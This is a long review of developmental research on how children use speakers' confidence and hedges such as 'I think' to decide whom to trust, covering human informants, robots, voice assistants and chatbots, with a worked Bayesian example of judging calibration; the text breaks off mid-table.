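A broader form of the confidence heuristic, the tendency to take a confident speaker for a knowledgeable one, appears later. In another of Fobert's studies, with 84 children, school-age children expected confident informants to be knowledgeable, but preschoolers did not. Juteau reports that six- to eight-year-olds thought someone who had named objects confidently would know more words, but not more facts or skills.

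However, when Brosseau-Liard and colleagues asked children who had seen only how confident each woman was which one was "smarter", 37 of 48 chose the confident one. These children answered just after watching her be confident, whereas those in the 2024 experiment answered after several rounds of neutral reading. Preschoolers may judge a person clever just after seeing her be confident but not apply that judgment in a new situation.

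### School-age children and two witnesses

By the time children start school, they can use speakers' confidence for more than choosing which speaker to believe. In *Children Use the Relative Confidence of People With Conflicting Perspectives*, Baer, Engelmann and Kidd (2025) asked 92 children aged five to ten to help a monster detective. In each round, the child saw four suspects who differed in one feature, such as having 9, 10, 11 or 12 spots. Two witnesses then gave evidence. A sure witness said "I remember!" in a fast, loud voice, and an unsure one said "maybe" and "I guess" in a slow, quiet one. When the witnesses disagreed, they always pointed to two suspects with exactly one other suspect between them.

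When one witness was sure and the other wasn't, children of all ages favoured the sure one. Five- to seven-year-olds chose that witness's suspect 54% of the time, and eight- to ten-year-olds did so 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the four suspects would give 25%.

Younger and older children responded differently when the witnesses disagreed but were equally sure or equally unsure. If one witness remembers 9 spots and the other 11, both may be slightly off, so the monster in the middle is a reasonable suspect. Eight- to ten-year-olds chose it 48% of the time, and five- to seven-year-olds 23% of the time, no more than chance. The researchers used a model to estimate that the change happens at about 8.4 years. Younger children may have assumed that they had to agree with one witness or the other, so the result doesn't prove that they can't combine two opinions.

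The older children weighted the witnesses' answers by confidence. They leaned towards the sure witness when there was one and chose an answer in between when there wasn't. This is closer to how a listener should treat a hedge, since "I think it's 9" should make 9 less certain without ruling it out.

Other findings also suggest a change in middle childhood. In a study by Kominsky and colleagues that Juteau describes, five- to eight-year-olds preferred a confident speaker whose answers were implausible, while nine- and ten-year-olds preferred a hesitant speaker whose answers made sense. According to the psychologist Rachel Severson, whose work UBC Psychology's *New research* summarises, older children also see hesitation over a moral dilemma as a sign of careful thought. A child of that age could therefore take "might" as a sign of careful thought in "it might be wrong to tell" but as a sign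 of ignorance in "it might be Canberra".

These experiments show that children can rank a sure speaker above an unsure one, but they do not measure what probability children attach to a word. The hesitant informants say "I guess", "I think" or "maybe", and the experimenters do not ask children how often a "probably" should come true or whether "possible" is weaker than "likely". Juteau notes that research on confidence has largely left out older children, and these experiments stop at about age ten. Since even adults disagree widely about "possible", there is little reason to expect teenagers to agree on it.

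### When there is only one speaker

Nearly all of these experiments give the child a choice between two people, which makes the hesitant one easy to spot and reject. Preferring "I know" to "I think" doesn't show that a child would doubt "I think" on its own. A chatbot usually gives only one answer. If it begins with "I think", the child has no more confident answer to choose instead and must decide whether to accept it, ask somebody else or look it up.

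A few studies have used a single speaker. In one of their five experiments, Gelpí and colleagues showed 118 three-year-olds a machine that lit up and played music when certain blocks touched it. A woman brought out two blocks and told the child which was better at making the machine go. To some children she said that she had played with the blocks a lot and really knew. To others she said that she had never played with them, had no idea which was better and was just going to guess. She then left the room.

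In the simplest version, an assistant immediately asked the child to choose a block. Of 40 children, 34 chose the one the woman had recommended, and the researchers found no conclusive difference between those who had heard her claim to know and those who had heard her guess. Adults who did a similar task online followed the recommendation 97% of the time when the speaker claimed to know and 79% when she was guessing.

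The result for three-year-olds is weaker than it appears. With 20 children in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference as large as the adults'. Following a guess was also reasonable, because the other block had nothing in its favour. Even a child who thought the guess worthless had no reason to reject it, and most adults followed it too.

A single speaker's hedges seem to matter more when the child has some evidence against what the speaker says. In a study by Jaswal and Malone, which Juteau also describes, three-year-olds saw objects such as a cross between a key and a spoon that looked mostly like a key. When an adult said "This is a spoon", the children treated it as something for eating cereal. When the adult said "I think" and looked unsure, they ignored the name and went by the object's appearance.

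Results from the music machine suggest something similar. Before choosing, some of the three-year-olds in the study by Gelpí and colleagues saw the recommended block work two times out of six and the other block two times out of three. Of those who had heard the woman claim to know, 35% (7 children) still chose her block, compared with 10% (2 children) of those who had heard her guess. These numbers are too small to settle anything. An earlier experiment by Bridgers and colleagues found the same pattern in four-year-olds. When a block worked every time, the children stuck with it whatever an informant said. When it worked two times in three, they were more willing to believe someone who contradicted the evidence if that person claimed to know.

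Children may therefore use a hedge mainly to settle a conflict between what they hear and what they already believe. If so, hedges will help least when a child knows nothing about a subject and most needs help, because the child has no belief to compare with the hedged answer. Gelpí and colleagues cite a related finding that young children may still accept claims from an informant with a poor record when they have no other source.

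School-age children notice when a lone speaker is unsure. In Juteau's thesis, 143 children aged seven to ten watched a woman give directions to a museum, either confidently or hesitantly. Those who saw the hesitant version rated her lower on knowing the way and explaining it, and slightly lower on being smart and knowing things, but they did not rate her as less nice. When simply asked what they thought of her, 27 of 66 children who saw the hesitant version mentioned her hesitancy, while only 1 of the 67 who saw the confident version mentioned her confidence. People seem to treat confidence as normal and notice when it is missing, so a lone hedge may stand out.

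But the woman in the video hesitated for over a minute, with shrugs, a puzzled face and a rising voice. A single "I think" in a written answer is far easier to miss. The children also only gave opinions about her and did not have to decide whether to follow her directions.

Children can agree with a speaker without believing her. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children tested an experimenter's surprising claim and found it false. Between 29% and 43% of them, depending on the experimenter, still endorsed it when asked, perhaps out of politeness. A child who repeats a hedged answer may likewise privately doubt it.

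A better test would give children one answer, with or without a hedge, and measure whether they check it. Young children can check answers. Gelpí and colleagues describe a study in which four- to seven-year-olds who had encountered inaccurate information did more fact-checking before they accepted new claims. But those children were responding to mistakes they could detect, whereas a hedge is meant to make them careful before they have seen any mistake.

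### Do children hedge when they are wrong?

Children use hedges as well as hear them. If they were wrong more often when they said "I think", they might learn from experience that the phrase signals a less reliable answer.

Three-year-olds show uncertainty mainly through gesture, tone and sounds like "umm", according to Hübscher, Vincze and Prieto. By five, children have begun to use "I think" and "maybe", though less often than adults. In *Do Young Children Use Verbal Disfluency as a Cue*, West, Baer and colleagues (2025) put questions of varying difficulty to 60 children aged five to eight, such as what baby swans are called and which side of a screen had more dots. After each pair of questions, the children picked the answer they felt surer of.

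The children's speech did reflect their accuracy. They took 2.4 seconds on average to begin a wrong answer and 1.2 seconds to begin a right one. Hedges took up 2.7% of their speaking time on wrong answers and 0.7% on right ones, and "umm" and similar sounds were also more common on wrong answers.

Hedges were rare, though. Each child answered up to 48 questions, got about half wrong and used about five hedges. Even if each hedge had accompanied a different wrong answer, about 18 wrong answers would have had no hedge. (The researchers counted "I don't know" as wrong, so in a few of these the child openly admitted not knowing.) A listener would therefore learn something from a child's hedge but very little from its absence.

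The hedges were also a poor guide to how sure the children felt. The children had a fair sense of what they knew, since the answers they picked as their better ones were right 73% of the time, compared with 33% for those they rejected. West and colleagues looked separately at the cases where a child preferred a wrong answer or rejected a right one, and there hedges and "umms" had no reliable connection with the child's choice. A six-year-old's "I think" may be a by-product of a hard question more than a deliberate warning to the listener.

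Adults can ask children directly how sure they are, but how well the answers match the children's accuracy appears to depend on the task as well as on age. Winsor, Flowe and colleagues (2021), in *Child Witness Expressions of Certainty Are Informative*, reanalysed earlier studies and concluded that children's confidence is informative about the accuracy of their memory from the age of eight, and perhaps earlier. They also ran an experiment in which 2,205 children aged 4 to 17 tried to pick a person they had seen on video out of a police line-up. But in a more recent experiment, *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, child witnesses who identified a suspect with the highest level of confidence were right only about 56% of the time, little better than chance. Older children reached about 70%.

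Being aware of their own doubts may not help children much in judging how reliable other people are. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* (Baer, Malik and Odic, 2021) reports four studies in which children picked which of their own judgements about the sizes of shapes they were surer of, and also picked the more reliable of two informants. The researchers expected children who were good at one task to be good at the other, but found no consistent link.

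## Can listeners tell justified confidence from bluff?

Preschoolers tend to prefer a speaker who sounds sure, but anyone can sound sure. Suppose two museum guides each answer ten questions and get seven right. Ana says "definitely" every time. Ben says "definitely" six times and is right each time, and says "I think" four times and is right once. A visitor can believe Ben's firm answers and look up the other four, but can't tell which of Ana's answers to look up, because her three mistakes sound just like her right answers.

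Ana and Ben are equally accurate, but Ana sounds more confident, so neither accuracy nor confidence would lead a visitor to choose Ben. Ben's advantage is his better calibration. To notice it, the visitor has to remember how sure each guide sounded about each answer and then find out which answers were wrong.

### Two witnesses and one mistake

Adults can judge calibration from very little evidence. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues report two experiments on how errors affect a witness's credibility. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

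Although the mistake had nothing to do with the accident, it counted against the confident witness because it showed that she could feel sure and be wrong. The researchers warned people to express appropriate confidence, because one confident error can cast doubt on everything else they say.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. They concluded that credibility depends on whether a source's beliefs were justified. On this view, people may forgive a confident mistake if the speaker had good grounds for it. For example, they may forgive someone who wrongly said a shop was open because she had seen its lights on and its door ajar.

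Young children don't seem to judge witnesses this way. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, Tenney and colleagues (2011) told five- and six-year-olds and adults a story about someone hitting a ball through a window. One witness was sure that it was sunny, that the ball was red and that Tyler had hit it. The other was sure that it was sunny and that Kenny had hit the ball, but thought "maybe" the ball was blue. At first, both children and adults tended to believe the witness who was sure of everything.

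The researchers then revealed that it had indeed been sunny but the ball was white. Both witnesses had been wrong about the ball, but only one had claimed to know its colour. Adults now favoured the witness who had hedged about the colour. The children still favoured the one who had been sure throughout, and they made the same kind of choice in a version about learning new words.

Adults who had to do a second task at the same time believed the witness who was sure of everything, just as the children did. They presumably still understood that people can bluff, but were too distracted to apply that knowledge. The children might therefore have failed because applying it takes effort, not because they lacked it. Busy adults may also be misled by a confident mistake as easily as six-year-olds.

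### When children can see who looked

The witness task is hard because the witnesses differ in their confidence about only one fact, and children learn that both were wrong about it only after they have chosen whom to believe. Susan Birch, Rachel Severson and Adam Baimel (2020) made the task easier in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*. In three experiments with 662 children aged 3 to 12, they let the children see whether each speaker had any basis for what she said.

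In the first experiment, 502 children watched a man show two women four covered boxes, each with a picture of an animal inside. One woman named every animal confidently ("I know it's a rabbit"), while the other hesitated ("maybe a puppy?"). About half of the children saw both women look inside the boxes before answering, so the confident woman had good reason to be sure. The other children saw that neither woman had looked, so the confident woman was bluffing and the hesitant one was right to hesitate. The experimenter told these children that both women's answers were wrong, because children in a pilot had suggested that the confident woman must have peeked.

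Both women then looked at pictures of strange animals and named them confidently. One called an animal a "Modi" and the other called it a "Toma". The children chose which name to believe and which woman to ask about other animals.

Five- and six-year-olds chose the previously confident woman 57% of the time if she had looked in the boxes and 48% of the time if she had bluffed. For children aged seven and over, the figures were 55% and 51%. Three- and four-year-olds chose her about half the time in both cases. The bluff had a larger effect when the researchers asked which woman was smarter. The reported odds imply that about 72% of children chose the confident woman if she had looked and about 54% if she had bluffed. This gap appeared at about age 4.8.

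The bluff removed the confident woman's advantage. Overall, the children who had seen it split about evenly between her and the hesitant woman when choosing whom to learn from. They may have trusted the bluffer less, or they may have given the hesitant woman some credit while still disliking her manner. To find out which, Birch and her colleagues ran two further experiments in which the women were equally confident or equally hesitant.

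In the experiment with two confident women, only one looked inside the boxes. The 84 children, aged four to eight, later chose her answers about new animals 58% of the time, and 73% of the children said she was smarter. Birch and colleagues conclude that children distrust unjustified confidence from about age four. The evidence at that age is thin, since it comes from only 33 four-year-olds, and their choices of whom to learn from differed from chance only on a one-sided test. Children of all ages also struggled with the simpler question of what was in a box. Only 58% of their answers agreed with the woman who had looked, although the other woman could not have known.

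In the remaining experiment, 76 children aged five to eight watched two women hesitate, one who had just looked at a picture and one who hadn't. The second woman's hesitancy was warranted, because she lacked the knowledge. If children valued warranted hesitancy, they should have preferred her when both women later named new animals confidently. They had no reliable preference, and seven- and eight-year-olds did no better than five- and six-year-olds. The children also didn't agree on which woman was smarter, but tended to pick the actress Andrea whichever part she played.

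An experiment by Huh, Grossman and Friedman, which Birch and colleagues also describe, fits this pattern. Preschoolers heard a confident speaker and a cautious one disagree about the best shop for ice cream. The children trusted the confident speaker when both speakers were well informed, but had no preference when both were only partly informed.

### Is there really an asymmetry?

Birch and colleagues cautiously propose that children go through three stages. At first, they trust confident people and ignore hesitant ones. From about four or five, they become wary of people who have been confident without good reason, but they still avoid hesitant people. Sometime after eight, they learn that a hesitant person can be worth listening to if the hesitation was justified.

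If this is right, a source that hedges honestly gains no credibility with a seven-year-old. The hedge makes the child less likely to believe that answer, as it should, but no more likely to believe the source's firm answers later.

The evidence that children mark down unjustified confidence is stronger than the evidence that they give no credit for warranted hesitancy. The first finding comes from two experiments, one of them very large. The second depends mainly on one experiment with 76 children, which found no effect but could have missed a small one. Birch and her colleagues urge caution about the second finding because a woman who hesitates after looking might have seen something unclear, which would be a good reason to hesitate.

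A sensible listener might also have had no preference between the two hesitant women in that experiment. Someone who says "maybe a puppy?" about a picture she has just seen seems timid. If a timid person later says "I know it's a Modi", she is probably right, since it takes a lot to make her sound sure. Her later confidence deserves about as much trust as that of the woman who had hesitated only because she hadn't looked. A bluffer's later confidence deserves much less, so the children had a much better reason to choose between two confident women than between two hesitant ones.

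A fairer test of warranted hesitancy compares a person who hesitates when she doesn't know with one who bluffs. The first experiment did this, and children of five and over split about evenly between the two, though they may have been giving the hesitant woman some credit.

### What a confident mistake reveals

Gelpí and colleagues built a mathematical model of a listener who judges an informant's calibration. The listener sees what the informant claims, how sure she sounds and, later, whether the claim was true. From this, the listener estimates whether she knew the answer, whether she generally knows about such things, and how good her self-knowledge is. An informant with good self-knowledge says she is sure when she knows and that she is guessing when she doesn't, with occasional slips. One with poor self-knowledge sounds sure or unsure at random.

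A simplified, invented case shows how the reasoning works. The listener starts with a prior probability of 0.5 that an informant has good self-knowledge rather than poor. An informant who doesn't know the answer claims to be certain with probability 0.1 if her self-knowledge is good and 0.5 if it is poor. Informants who know the answer never get it wrong, so a mistake shows that the informant didn't know.

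Imagine 200 informants who have all made a mistake, 100 with good self-knowledge and 100 with poor. Of those with good self-knowledge, 10 claimed to be certain and 90 said they were guessing. Of those with poor self-knowledge, 50 claimed to be certain and 50 said they were guessing. So 60 informants made a confident mistake, and only 10 of them have good self-knowledge. Another 140 offered their mistake as a guess, and 90 of them have good self-knowledge. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers:

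*after a confident mistake: (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17*

*after a mistake offered as a guess: (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64*

Both informants were wrong, but the listener should now treat them very differently. Suppose the next question has two possible answers, and each informant has a 50% chance of knowing the right one and otherwise picks at random. When an informant with good self-knowledge knows the answer, she claims to be certain 90% of the time. The table shows how often the listener should expect her next answer to be right.

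| What the informant did before | Chance of good self-knowledge | Next answer is right if she says "I know" | Next answer is right if she says "I'm guessing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a confident mistake | 17% | 78% | 72% |
| Made a mistake but said she was guessing | 64% | 88% | 62% |

Compared with the informant who bluffed, the one who admitted she was guessing deserves more trust when she next says "I know" and less when she next says "I'm guessing", because her hedges are informative. Her two phrases differ by 26 points, while the bluffer's differ by about 7. A listener who judges calibration therefore learns whose hedges to heed as well as whom to believe.

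A listener who assumes that everyone has good self-knowledge would expect either informant to be right 95% of the time when they say "I know", and so would trust both too much, especially the one who bluffed. According to Gelpí and her colleagues, young children may reason somewhat like this.

### Which version of the model fits which age

Gelpí and colleagues tested the model with their music machine. An informant said which of two blocks worked better, claiming either to know or to be guessing. In the clearest version, the block she picked failed all six times and the other worked all six times. She then returned with two new blocks and said she knew which was better, whether she had first claimed to know or to be guessing.

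In an online experiment with 296 adults, after a speaker had been wrong, the odds that people followed her new advice were about a third as high if she had claimed to know as if she had admitted to guessing. The difference disappeared when the evidence against her was less clear because the block she had picked worked some of the time. This makes sense because a good block can have an unlucky run, so she might have been right. In another experiment with 277 adults, a wrong guess barely lowered people's ratings of the speaker's later advice compared with a correct guess.

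Three-year-olds followed her new advice about 80% of the time, even though they had just seen her block do worse. Whether they had heard her claim to know or heard her guess made no clear difference. In an earlier study by Bridgers and colleagues, four-year-olds did not reliably trust a speaker less after she made a confident mistake.

Seeing one informant at a time might make the comparison too hard, so the researchers showed another group of four-year-olds two informants together. Both recommended the same useless block, but one said she knew and the other said she was guessing. They then disagreed about two new blocks, and both claimed to know. Adults given a similar task favoured the informant who had admitted she was guessing, but the 49 four-year-olds split about evenly.

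The researchers compared the full model with simpler versions that leave out the informant's general knowledge, her self-knowledge or both. In the version without self-knowledge, the listener takes everyone's confidence as an honest report. In the version without general knowledge, the listener doesn't use a mistake about one block to judge whether the informant knows about others. The last column is calculated from their reported scores.

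| Listeners | What the best-fitting version tracks | How clear the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, one informant | General knowledge and self-knowledge | Overwhelming in both experiments |
| Adults, two informants | General knowledge and self-knowledge | About 2.5 times better supported than a version without self-knowledge, or about 30 times when a final either-or question is included |
| Four-year-olds, one informant | General knowledge only | About 3 times better supported than the full model |
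| Four-year-olds, two informants | Neither | At least 40 times better supported than the others |
| Three-year-olds, one informant | General knowledge only | Barely ahead of a version that tracks neither |

The table is good evidence that adults consider an informant's self-knowledge, but much weaker evidence of what four-year-olds do instead. The two results for four-year-olds conflict on whether they track general knowledge. The researchers hadn't expected the result with two informants and suggest that the versions' predictions were too similar to tell apart. Their method of comparison also penalises a model for each extra assumption, so a complex model can lose if there are too few data to show its advantage.

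Gelpí and her colleagues suggest that young children may treat confidence as a sign of the speaker's current situation rather than a lasting trait, which fits the results of Juteau and colleagues. A child who thinks this way has no reason to trust a speaker's "I know" less after an earlier bluff.

### Where children seem to do better

Other experiments give a more favourable picture. *Trust comes when you admit what you don't know* (Kushnir, Sobel and Sabbagh, 2022) describes one in which some four-year-olds met an adult who admitted not knowing the names of common objects such as a ball, a book and a cup. Others met an adult who claimed to know the names but got them all wrong, such as by calling the ball "a shoe". Children were still willing to learn from the adult who had admitted ignorance, even about new words. They stopped trusting the one who had been confidently wrong and would not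 believe her about where a toy was hidden, even when they knew she could help.

The children may simply have been counting mistakes, which would explain this result without any early respect for honest doubt. The adult who said she didn't know had never told them anything false. In the music machine experiments, both kinds of informant made a mistake, so counting mistakes couldn't distinguish them, and four-year-olds treated them alike.

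Children can also learn from a hedge about something that is itself uncertain. McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) showed five-year-olds a music machine that black objects always set off and yellow ones never did. Red objects worked about two times in three, and white ones about one in three. Some children heard a speaker say without hedging that red ones make it go and white ones do not. As Kushnir and colleagues explain, these children later had trouble telling the unreliable objects from those that always or never worked. Children who heard that "maybe" the red ones "sometimes" make it go did not have this trouble.

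The hedge helped these children because it described the machine correctly. But the speaker used "maybe" and "sometimes" together, and "sometimes" states a fact about the red objects rather than expressing doubt, so the experiment can't show that "maybe" would have helped by itself. As Gelpí and colleagues note, the children also didn't have to judge how well a speaker's confidence had matched her past accuracy.

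Children's opinions of people suggest that they appreciate honest doubt at an earlier age. *Do children value intellectual humility over intellectual arrogance?* reports two studies with 229 children aged 4 to 11. The children were asked who was more likable, knowledgeable, nice and smart: a person who was appropriately uncertain (intellectual humility) or one who was more confident than warranted (intellectual arrogance). By about five and a half, children preferred the humble person, and the preference grew stronger with age. It held even when the children couldn't tell whether the humble person was accurate.

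Gelpí and colleagues cite earlier studies that suggested a later age, with children preferring humble people from about seven and younger children showing no consistent preference. A preference for a humble person over an arrogant one could come from disliking arrogance, so the comparison can't show that children value humility itself.

The same problem affects the 2016 study by Kominsky and colleagues, in which children stopped preferring the confident speaker at about age nine. As Birch and colleagues describe it, some of the questions had no knowable answer, such as how many leaves are on all the trees in the world. One person gave a precise figure in the hundreds of trillions, and the other said "I don't know" and explained that an exact answer was impossible. The younger children recognised that such questions were harder than ones with knowable answers, such as how many windows the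 White House has, but they still preferred the person who gave a number. The older children may have admired the honest answer or found the other one absurd.

Research by Shailee Woodard, Rachel Severson and colleagues (2026) found that older children take hesitation about a moral question as a sign of careful thought, which is the clearest case of children giving credit for hesitation. The research suggests that children become more discerning about confidence by about age eight, according to Shimek in *UM Research Studies How Children Decide Who and What to Trust*.

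Severson, Lau and colleagues (2017) explain why hesitation might count in a speaker's favour on moral questions but not on factual ones. A speaker who hesitates over whether to break a promise in order to help a friend may know all the facts and still find the choice hard.

Younger children may have some sense of this too. *Seeing Gray in a World of Black and White* (Li and Kushnir, 2025) reports two studies with a total of 204 participants. In the first, some five- to eight-year-olds heard about characters who had to choose between two kind actions, and others heard about characters who had to choose between a kind action and a selfish one. The researchers conclude that children appreciate people who approach moral dilemmas with humility.

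### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement depends on what the doubtful speaker said. The adult who couldn't name a ball and the person who declined to count leaves both said "I don't know" and made no false claims. The witness who thought the ball was blue and the woman who guessed there was a puppy in the box hedged but gave wrong answers. Children may forgive an admission of ignorance long before they forgive a wrong guess. A chatbot's hedged answer is also a guess, so the more encouraging results are a poor guide to how a child would treat the chatbot if that answer turned out to be wrong.

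Results also depend on whether researchers ask children about the speaker or about her claims. In experiments by Birch and colleagues, unjustified confidence had a much larger effect on which speaker children thought was smarter than on whose animal names they believed. The study of intellectual humility measured only judgments of the speaker. A child may therefore think less of an overconfident speaker and still accept her next answer. Children's sensitivity to calibration looks weakest in their choice of answer, which is the measure that matters for reliance.

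Birch and her colleagues think their five- and six-year-olds noticed bluffing, while those who heard about the broken window did not, because the box task required less mental work. Children in the box experiments saw four examples of unjustified confidence and could recognise each one as it happened. Children who heard the witnesses had one example and had to reinterpret it after they learned the ball's real colour. Adults also failed when they were distracted, which supports this explanation. It doesn't explain the music machine results as easily, because the four-year-olds there saw the recommended block fail repeatedly and still didn't hold the informant's confidence against her. They were younger, though, and had heard only one confident claim before it failed.

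The box experiments made the task easier than it is in ordinary life. Each woman's confidence either always matched what she knew or never did, and the children chose whom to believe straight afterwards. A real speaker might be overconfident a quarter of the time, and the listener might discover a mistake days later, after forgetting how sure the speaker had sounded.

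## Do children judge machines as they judge people?

The speakers in these experiments were human, apart from a few puppets and storybook characters. Children also ask voice assistants, search engines and chatbots questions, and they may interpret "I think" differently when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a teacher. Researchers have mostly studied how children respond to a machine's past accuracy, not to its hedges.

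### Robots and voice assistants with a record

*Living in a digital ecology* (Geng, Zeng and Huang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 180 Chinese preschoolers, just over four years old on average, each learned words from a voice assistant, a robot or a person. Some of these informants had been accurate before and others hadn't. The children trusted accurate machines and distrusted inaccurate ones, but they generally trusted people, even those who had been wrong.

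Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant...*, found this leniency towards people only in younger children. They tested 120 children in Singapore aged three to five, each with only one informant, either a person or NAO, a small humanoid robot. Children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person. When the informant had been wrong, children under about four years and seven months trusted the person more than the robot, while older children treated the two alike. Most of Geng's participants were probably young enough for the younger group, so the two results are consistent. Li suggests in Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* that children rely more on an informant's record as they get older.

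Other experiments make children choose between a robot that is right and a person who is wrong. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) summarises one in which five-year-olds preferred to learn from the robot and three-year-olds had no preference. It made no difference whether the robot looked like a person or a truck. According to The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?*, the five-year-olds mostly thought the robot had only mechanical parts inside, so they weren't mistaking it for a living thing. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found a similar change between ages three and five with informants that didn't speak.

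At three, children seem to excuse mistakes from a person that they don't excuse from a robot, and by five they mostly rely on accuracy. But preschoolers aren't generally suspicious of machines. Stower, Kappas and Sommer, in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a person naming objects. The children preferred names from whichever had been accurate, and when both had been accurate they tended to prefer the robot's. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* points out that novelty may have been part of the robot's appeal.

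### A partner that starts making mistakes

A real assistant is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, recruited 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults to play an eight-round online game. Each played with either a NAO robot or a young woman, shown in recorded videos. In every round, the partner suggested one of three invented names for a strange object, and the player then chose a name. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

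In the first round, about 61% of children followed their partner, whether it was a robot or a person, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Most still followed it after one mistake. After two mistakes, most groups of children followed it no more often than chance.

The researchers measured how much the share of suggestions each player accepted fell from rounds one to five, when nearly all the suggestions were right, to rounds six to eight, when all of them were wrong. A larger drop means that reliance followed accuracy more closely. The drop was 45 percentage points for six- and seven-year-olds and 33 for adults, so the older children did better than the adults by this measure. Four- and five-year-olds didn't differ reliably from either group.

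This comparison combines players with robot partners and players with human partners, although the paper's title mentions robots. It shows that school-age children give up on an inaccurate partner faster than adults do, but it does not show that they judge machines more harshly than they judge people.

Flanagan and colleagues did find one difference in how children responded to robots and people. After each wrong answer, some partners said "oops I made a mistake", some added "I am so sorry", and some said "ha ha I told you the wrong one". Among six- and seven-year-olds, the odds of following a partner that apologised were about three times as high for a robot as for a person. This estimate is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from 1.1 to 10 times. The researchers suggest that older children hear a person's apology as mere good manners but take a robot's as sincere,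 perhaps even as a promise to do better, although the robot in the game kept giving wrong answers after it apologised.

### What children expect a machine to know

Children who thought the robot knew the answers to a lot of questions trusted it more in the word game. Whether they thought it had a mind made no clear difference. Children's trust in a machine may therefore depend more on what they think it knows than on whether they think of it as a person.

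By school age, many children expect a search engine to know a great deal. *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions about the past, present, and future* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2025) asked 164 children aged seven to ten whether Google or a person would answer a question better. Children of all these ages preferred Google for past events, and their trust in it for current events rose with age. They doubted that either could answer questions about the future but still preferred Google. They often explained that it has access to a lot of information. In a study of four- to eight-year-olds presented through the Society for Research in Child Development, younger children were warier of unfamiliar search engines, while older children trusted familiar and unfamiliar ones equally.

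Children don't extend this trust to every subject. Murugavel and Girouard, in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their health. Nearly all (98%) chose a doctor over a chatbot, but 40% chose a chatbot over an ordinary grown-up. Some recognised that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate but can't experience things or empathise.

Other research suggests that children expect too much of conversational machines. Oh and colleagues (2025) studied children's trust in Curio, which Harvard LearnLab's *Science and Curiosity with AI* describes as a child-friendly question-answering app. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites this work among studies in which children thought such systems more knowledgeable and reliable than they are, especially when the systems provided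 little information about their limits. It also cites Hoehl and colleagues (2024) for the finding that older children are less likely than younger ones to treat a machine as human, but more likely to trust its information.

That seems to contradict the word game, where older children were more sceptical. The difference may be that players in the game learned after every round whether the partner had been right. A child who asks a chatbot about volcanoes usually gets no such feedback and has to rely on a general belief about what chatbots know.

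Children who believe a machine can look everything up could also find its hedges harder to understand. When a classmate says "I think it's Canberra", a child can guess that the classmate has half forgotten a lesson. A child who thinks a chatbot has all the world's information sees no obvious reason why its answer would be uncertain, and may dismiss "I think" as a manner of speaking.

### What does a machine lose by being confidently wrong?

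Birch and colleagues note that adults tend to vote for more confident political candidates and to trust confident witnesses in mock trials. This is often sensible, and one explanation is the commitment account of confidence, in which "definitely" is a kind of guarantee. Vullioud and colleagues developed this account in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (2017), drawing on work by Dan Sperber and colleagues in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) on how listeners protect themselves from bad information.

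Suppose a colleague says that the last train definitely leaves at midnight. If it turns out to leave at eleven, you will trust her less than if she had said "I think it's midnight". She knows this, so she has a reason to say "definitely" only when she is sure, and you have a reason to believe her when she says it. In experiments by Vullioud and colleagues, people were more likely to follow a confident adviser than an unconfident one who gave the same advice, but they trusted the unconfident adviser more once the advice proved wrong.

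This reasoning doesn't transfer easily to a chatbot. A child who catches a chatbot in a confident mistake sees it answer the next question in the same cheerful tone, and the mistake has no social consequences for it. Children also seem to see less intention behind a machine's errors. In the experiment by Stower and colleagues, they tended to judge that an inaccurate person was acting on purpose, but not that an inaccurate robot was. Children have little reason to hold a speaker to a guarantee if they don't think the speaker meant to give one.

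Children can still punish a machine by ignoring it, as those in the word game did. But the threat of lost trust keeps a speaker honest only if the speaker cares about being trusted. The company behind a chatbot does care, because it can lose customers, and it can retrain the system to sound less sure. An eight-year-old doesn't see the company's motives or the retraining. Even when the speaker is human, four-year-olds don't reliably judge a confident mistake more harshly than a hedged one, so the commitment account probably describes older listeners best.

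A machine's confidence can be informative even if the machine makes no commitment. A thermometer has no reputation to protect, yet people rely on it because its readings match the temperature. If engineers make a chatbot say "definitely" only when it is very likely to be right, the word is worth taking seriously. But the child needs evidence, from experience or from someone who knows, that this particular machine is usually right when it sounds sure, because the reasoning a child might apply to a person, "she wouldn't say so unless she was sure," doesn't help with a machine.

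### How sure do children want a chatbot to sound?

In their own study, Ozturk and colleagues let children choose a chatbot's confidence. In workshops in the United States, 115 learners built 119 chatbots. They wrote each bot's purpose, personality and rules, and set four sliders that controlled how it communicated.

The confidence slider had three levels. At the lowest, the bot hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". In the middle, it suggested an answer and told the user to verify it. At the highest, it stated the answer outright. A separate transparency slider controlled how openly the bot explained its reasoning and limits. The table gives the average final settings, where 1 is low, 2 is the starting position and 3 is high.

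| Group | Learners | Chatbots | Confidence | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school, aged about 7 to 9 | 76 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
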